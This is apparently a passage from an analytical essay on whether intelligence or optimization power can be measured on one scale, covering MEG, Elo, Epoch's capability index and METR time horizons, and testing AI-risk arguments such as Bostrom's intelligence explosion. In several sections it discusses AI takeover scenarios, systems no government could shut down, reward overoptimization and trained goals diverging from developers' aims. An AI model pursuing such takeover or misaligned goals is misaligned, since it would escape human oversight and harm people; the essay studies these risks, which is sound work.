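| Mouse's behavior | Yudkowsky's measure | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always toward the cheese | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.8 bits | 0.28 bits |
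| Random | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| Always away from the cheese | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the highest MEG score because its behavior is as unlikely to be an accident as always reaching the cheese. The paper notes that one could give such mice a negative score instead.

MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness rather than power. A general who always picks the better of two battle plans scores one bit, the same as the mouse, no matter how important the battle is. A mouse that makes ten two-way choices correctly scores ten bits, because there is more behavior to explain.

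In an experiment on a small grid, the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent still behaved optimally, but its score for that goal fell because many other behaviors would also have succeeded. When the method instead searched for the goal that best fitted the behavior, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as it would if those were the only goal squares.

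The score also depends on which variables the analyst considers. Any agent that acts predictably gets the maximum score if its goal can be defined as taking the actions it takes, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would mean little. Two almost identical agents can also get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different situations.

### A proof found by thousands of agents

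Suppose that 10,000 AI agents work for 88 hours on a famous open problem in mathematics and find a proof. The search takes 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for a single agent.

Yudkowsky's measure is hard to apply even to the agents' search for a proof, which should be an easy case. The search is selection in Demski's sense, since the agents can discard failed attempts and a computer can check a finished proof. But nobody has a list of the possible outcomes with their probabilities, and the plausible baselines give very different scores.

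One baseline is random text. If the proof takes a million bits to write down, it scores at most a million bits, and probably less, because an unknown number of other texts would also be valid proofs. Another baseline is the model's ordinary output. If each agent-hour were an independent attempt and only one succeeded, the success rate would imply a score of about 20 bits. But agents that build on one another's work don't make independent attempts, and this baseline leaves out what the model learned in training.

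A third baseline is what would have happened without the agents. Other mathematicians may have been close to a proof. If there was an even chance that one of them would have solved the problem by the end of the year, having a proof by then scores one bit.

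## Which arguments about AI risk need a single number

An argument can involve intelligence or optimization power without depending on its numerical value. We can test a premise by rescaling the scores in ways that preserve their order but change the gaps between them, such as taking logarithms. If rescaling can make the premise false, it requires a cardinal measure; otherwise it requires at most a ranking. Some premises concern particular tasks and require no score at all.

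### The growth formula and the intelligence explosion

Benthall breaks Bostrom's argument about a dangerous intelligence explosion into separate propositions. They need different kinds of measurement:

| Premise | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A system that is intelligent enough relative to its rivals can take over the world | A ranking, or success at particular tasks |
| Intelligence grows at a rate of optimization power divided by recalcitrance | A cardinal scale |
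| A system that improves itself adds to its own optimization power, so growth accelerates if recalcitrance is low enough | A cardinal scale |
| Almost any intelligent system will try to become more intelligent, because that helps with its other goals | No scale |
| A machine's goals are unlikely to match human values | No scale |
| Machines are easier to improve than human brains | A ranking, if both make the same improvement |
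| Exponential growth in intelligence leads to a takeover | A cardinal scale |

The premises about growth need units that Bostrom doesn't provide, but people can restate them in terms of time. The time between milestones is what matters for safety, such as the time from an AI that can do a researcher's job to one that no government could shut down. If intelligence grows according to dI/dt = I, with time in years, it takes 6.9 years to go from 1 to 1,000. Taking the natural logarithm of intelligence turns the growth into a straight line from 0 to 6.9, but it still takes 6.9 years. The restated argument has no formula to support it, so somebody has to estimate the time from evidence.

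Recent forecasts take this form. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) discusses an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. "Twice as fast" can mean that one month now brings the progress that used to take two. A forecast that uses this meaning needs a record of past progress to extrapolate from, but no unit of intelligence.

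Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define it roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This definition depends on which of two research teams a company would choose, so it doesn't need a score either.

### Benthall's critique and the replies

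The roughly linear growth in Benthall's case of rising recalcitrance can still be fast. If a system improves each year by 100 times the gap between an average researcher and the best one, it crosses that gap in less than four days.

Benthall also argues that one important ability, prediction, is hard for a system to improve by itself. He models prediction as Bayesian updating, revising the probabilities of hypotheses as data come in. A system could calculate more accurately until its calculations were exact, and faster up to the limits of its hardware. It can't intelligently improve its prior, the probabilities it starts with, because in this model the prior is whatever bias did not come from data. Better data would help, but the system has to get them from the outside world. Benthall concludes that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware.

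Readers of Benthall's forum post objected that a limit far above human intelligence doesn't prevent an explosion near the human level. Another commenter agreed that Benthall had overreached but thought he was right that recalcitrance can't stay constant. Mold in a fridge and a nuclear explosion both look exponential at first and then level off, but they differ enormously in scale. A third commenter replied that good reasoning with limited memory depends on finding useful approximations, and that a system can learn better priors from experience. The commenter added that recalcitrance would prevent an explosion only if it rose at least in proportion to intelligence in the range that matters.

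This is the correct condition for growth to stop accelerating. If a system supplies all its own optimization power, in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance rises only with the square root of intelligence, intelligence grows with the square of time. But whether recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence or to its square root depends on how we number the levels of intelligence. Benthall's critique, which he describes as "not a decisive argument", therefore depends on the choice of units as much as Bostrom's formula does.

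### From human evolution to AI training

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, use human evolution as a warning about AI training. Natural selection favored genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced people who want sex and sweet food, and who now use contraception and artificial sweeteners. They argue that training an AI to get high scores similarly doesn't make it want what its developers want.

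The argument from evolution to AI risk does not depend on how powerful evolution was. Evolution selected for one thing and produced minds that wanted other things, and the difference became obvious when their environment changed. Gradient descent also selects for behavior during training, and many different goals could produce that behavior. A search with more feedback per step might match a network's goals to the objective more closely, or it might just get better scores from a network with different goals.

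Relative speed matters more for a related claim by Soares, the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will generalize far beyond its training but its good behavior will not. The usual precedent is humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a few thousand years while their genes changed little.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputed this precedent in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution changes genes once per generation, while a brain learns throughout its life. If a brain updated once a second, it would make about 800 million updates in a 25-year generation, and nearly all that learning used to disappear at death. Human abilities rose quickly once culture let people build on what earlier generations had learned. Pope argues that AI training doesn't lose progress in this way, because gradient descent directly adjusts the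 network itself and keeps the result.

Pope's argument compares the speeds of two kinds of learning, but it would work equally well with a million updates per generation. It requires that one kind is much faster than the other and that the faster kind's results used to be lost. Someone who expects a sharp left turn could answer that AI agents may develop a culture of their own, for instance by leaving notes for later agents or writing training data for their successors. A measure of optimization power wouldn't settle whether they will, because that depends on how developers build and use AI systems.

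### Harder optimization of a flawed objective

The argument that more optimization makes a flawed objective more dangerous requires only an ordering of amounts of optimization, as long as "more" means more of the same search. Suppose a planner draws random plans and picks the one with the highest score. One plan in 100 is good and scores 10. One in 10,000 is worthless but scores 11 because it exploits a flaw in the scoring. The rest are worthless and score 0.

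| Plans drawn | Chance of picking a good plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

The planner gets better up to a point and then much worse, as language models did in the overoptimization experiments. We can see this without knowing how many bits of optimization a thousand draws represent.

The argument also needs the premise that the objective's errors reach the top of its ranking. If the worthless plans that exploit the flaw scored 9 instead of 11, drawing more plans would always help, even though the objective would still be imperfect.

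A stronger version of the argument holds that a more powerful optimizer will do more damage with the same flawed objective, even when the search methods differ. A single number for optimization power wouldn't be enough to support this claim. A planner that makes only small changes to plans people have already approved might never find one that exploits the flaw, however long it searches.

### Overpowering people across domains

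Benthall lists the abilities that Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers: improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The argument about these abilities doesn't need a total score. If an AI were better than people at all of them, it would score higher however we weighted them. If it were better at only some, the result of a conflict would depend on which abilities mattered in that conflict. For example, an AI that could disable an army's computers might not need to be a better strategist.

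For a particular kind of contest, a scalar can work very well. Chess uses Elo ratings, which predict a player's average score per game from the difference between two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous Gwern Branwen, applies the formula to Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was about 2882, and the 2016 chess program Komodo, rated 3358. Komodo's expected score is 94% per game. This moderate advantage in each game becomes near certainty over a series. If we ignore draws and treat 94% as Komodo's chance of winning each game, it wins a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

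Elo ratings measure performance against a population of players in one game with fixed rules. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any predicted game result. The ratings also can't be used to predict who would win a conflict in which the human can unplug the computer.

### Computational complexity as an argument against superintelligence

Some critics argue that computational complexity will prevent AI from becoming much more capable than people. In Branwen's reconstruction of their argument, most important problems become enormously harder as they grow, so agents can solve only small cases, and the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. Solving slightly larger cases brings slightly larger rewards, which have small long-term effects. The critics conclude that the effects of all AIs together are small too.

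Branwen disputes nearly every step. The proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, while practical problems are often easier or need only a good approximation. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard example of a hard problem, yet researchers have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

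Whether one agent can solve only "slightly larger" problems than another depends on how quickly the required computation grows with the size of the problem. If each added city doubles the computation required, a million times as much computing power adds only 20 cities. If it grows with the square of the number of cities, the same advantage allows a thousand times as many cities. Small advantages can also have large effects, as in the chess match or in a business where profits are a few percent of revenue. Even an AI no more capable than a person could change society if people ran a billion copies of it.

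The writer Ramez Naam makes one version of the argument. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a mind √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Branwen replies that the AI could at least copy itself, and that Naam assumes it can't get more computing power.

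Naam's model also has a problem with units. Its difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, but if we replace every intelligence score with its square, the difficulty becomes proportional to intelligence. The squared relationship is meaningful only together with Naam's other assumption, that a mind with twice the intelligence does twice as much design work. Arguments based on the growth curve of intelligence need a cardinal scale, whether they conclude that intelligence will explode or that it can't.

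Branwen's replies show only that complexity theory doesn't rule out superintelligence, not that superintelligence is possible. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots could defeat humanity without solving the hardest problems efficiently, as long as their imperfect methods were better than ours.

### LeCun, Hassabis and general intelligence

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then leaving Meta, said in a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which people play worse than machines because they don't have enough memory to explore many lines of play.

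Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any practical, finite system must specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from, because of the no-free-lunch theorems. But he argued that brains and AI models are approximately Turing machines, so they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

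They agree that real systems specialize, so the theorems don't settle their disagreement. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is weaker than it seems, because a program that tries every possible answer is also very general if it has unlimited time. Branwen similarly argues that an ant could perhaps understand human civilization given billions of years and galaxies of notebooks, but it will die long before then.

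Neither position settles whether AI could be dangerous, since a system would only have to outdo people on the problems of our world. LeCun doubts the danger for a separate reason. He says that being intelligent doesn't make a system want to dominate.

### The case against a linear scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no single scale can rank all intelligent beings without arbitrary choices. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list and weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about as plausible, would give a very different result.

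They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities in some areas and surprising weaknesses in others. A mistake that no person would make is therefore weak evidence that a system isn't intelligent, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people are unintelligent. A high IQ test score is equally weak evidence that a system has broad ability, because such scores may go along with other abilities in people but need not in a machine.

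This undermines the idea that AI must pass through a recognizably human level on its way to superintelligence, but it doesn't make AI safer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who wait for AI to act just like them before worrying about superintelligence may be caught off guard.

How much a single scale leaves out depends partly on how strongly different abilities correlate, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge. Researchers can measure these correlations for the tasks they test.

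### Capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many AI benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare students who took different tests. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

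A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A statistical program looks for the values of capability (C), difficulty (D) and slope (α) that best fit all the known results. For example, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 164 should score 80%, and one with 166 should score 83%.

Epoch AI sets the zero point and unit of its index by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. A model at 166 therefore isn't 1.28 times as capable as one at 130. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

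Even the straight line depends on a convention. If we rewrote the formula using 10^(C/400), as Elo ratings do, capability would grow exponentially, by 8% a year. With e^C, it would grow by a factor of 1.2 million a year. All three versions predict the same benchmark scores, so we can't use those scores to determine whether intelligence is growing exponentially.

In fall 2026, the leading models were very close. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an index of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 in October, level with Gemini 4 Argon and just behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The two overall figures for Fable differ by two points, as much as Lee's gap between first and second place.

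*Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores on a set of standard benchmarks across a wide range of language models. But this share depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and an independent, task-specific part with a standard deviation of 1. General ability explains 90% of the variation if its standard deviation is 3, as it might be in a sample of old and new models, but only 20% if its standard deviation is 0.5, as it might be among leading models. A single index can therefore show clearly that models have improved over several years and still be a poor guide to which of today's best models suits a particular job.

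The index also measures performance only on the kinds of tasks in its benchmarks. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet replace its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested newer models and found that none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of employees.

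### Task time horizons

METR measures AI systems in units of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The researchers first time people with relevant expertise doing the tasks. For each model, they then fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, and find where the curve crosses 50%.

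In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent, because going from 50 minutes to 40 hours in 20 months takes 5.6 doublings, or one every 3.6 months.

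AI progress looks exponential when measured in human hours and linear on Epoch's index. Hours at least have a natural zero and meaningful ratios, but the ratios compare human time, not difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

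A horizon also depends on the required reliability. Suppose a model succeeds on half of 40-hour tasks and 80% of 8-hour tasks. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, the model would reach 99% only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

METR (2026) notes that a model that gets better at its hardest tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The curve fitted to the model's results has only two parameters, so more success on long tasks flattens it, which can lower the predicted success on easier ones.

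The choice of tasks matters at least as much. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of the test had only 14 tasks in the range that decided the leading models' horizons. Most were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning tasks, which AI companies specifically train their models to do. The 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

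A time horizon therefore depends on the set of tasks used to measure it, which are mostly software tasks with results that a program can check. It also doesn't directly give the optimization power in Bostrom's formula. METR says that working out how much a model speeds up research would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and writing code themselves. That would take much richer data, such as screen recordings of people at work.
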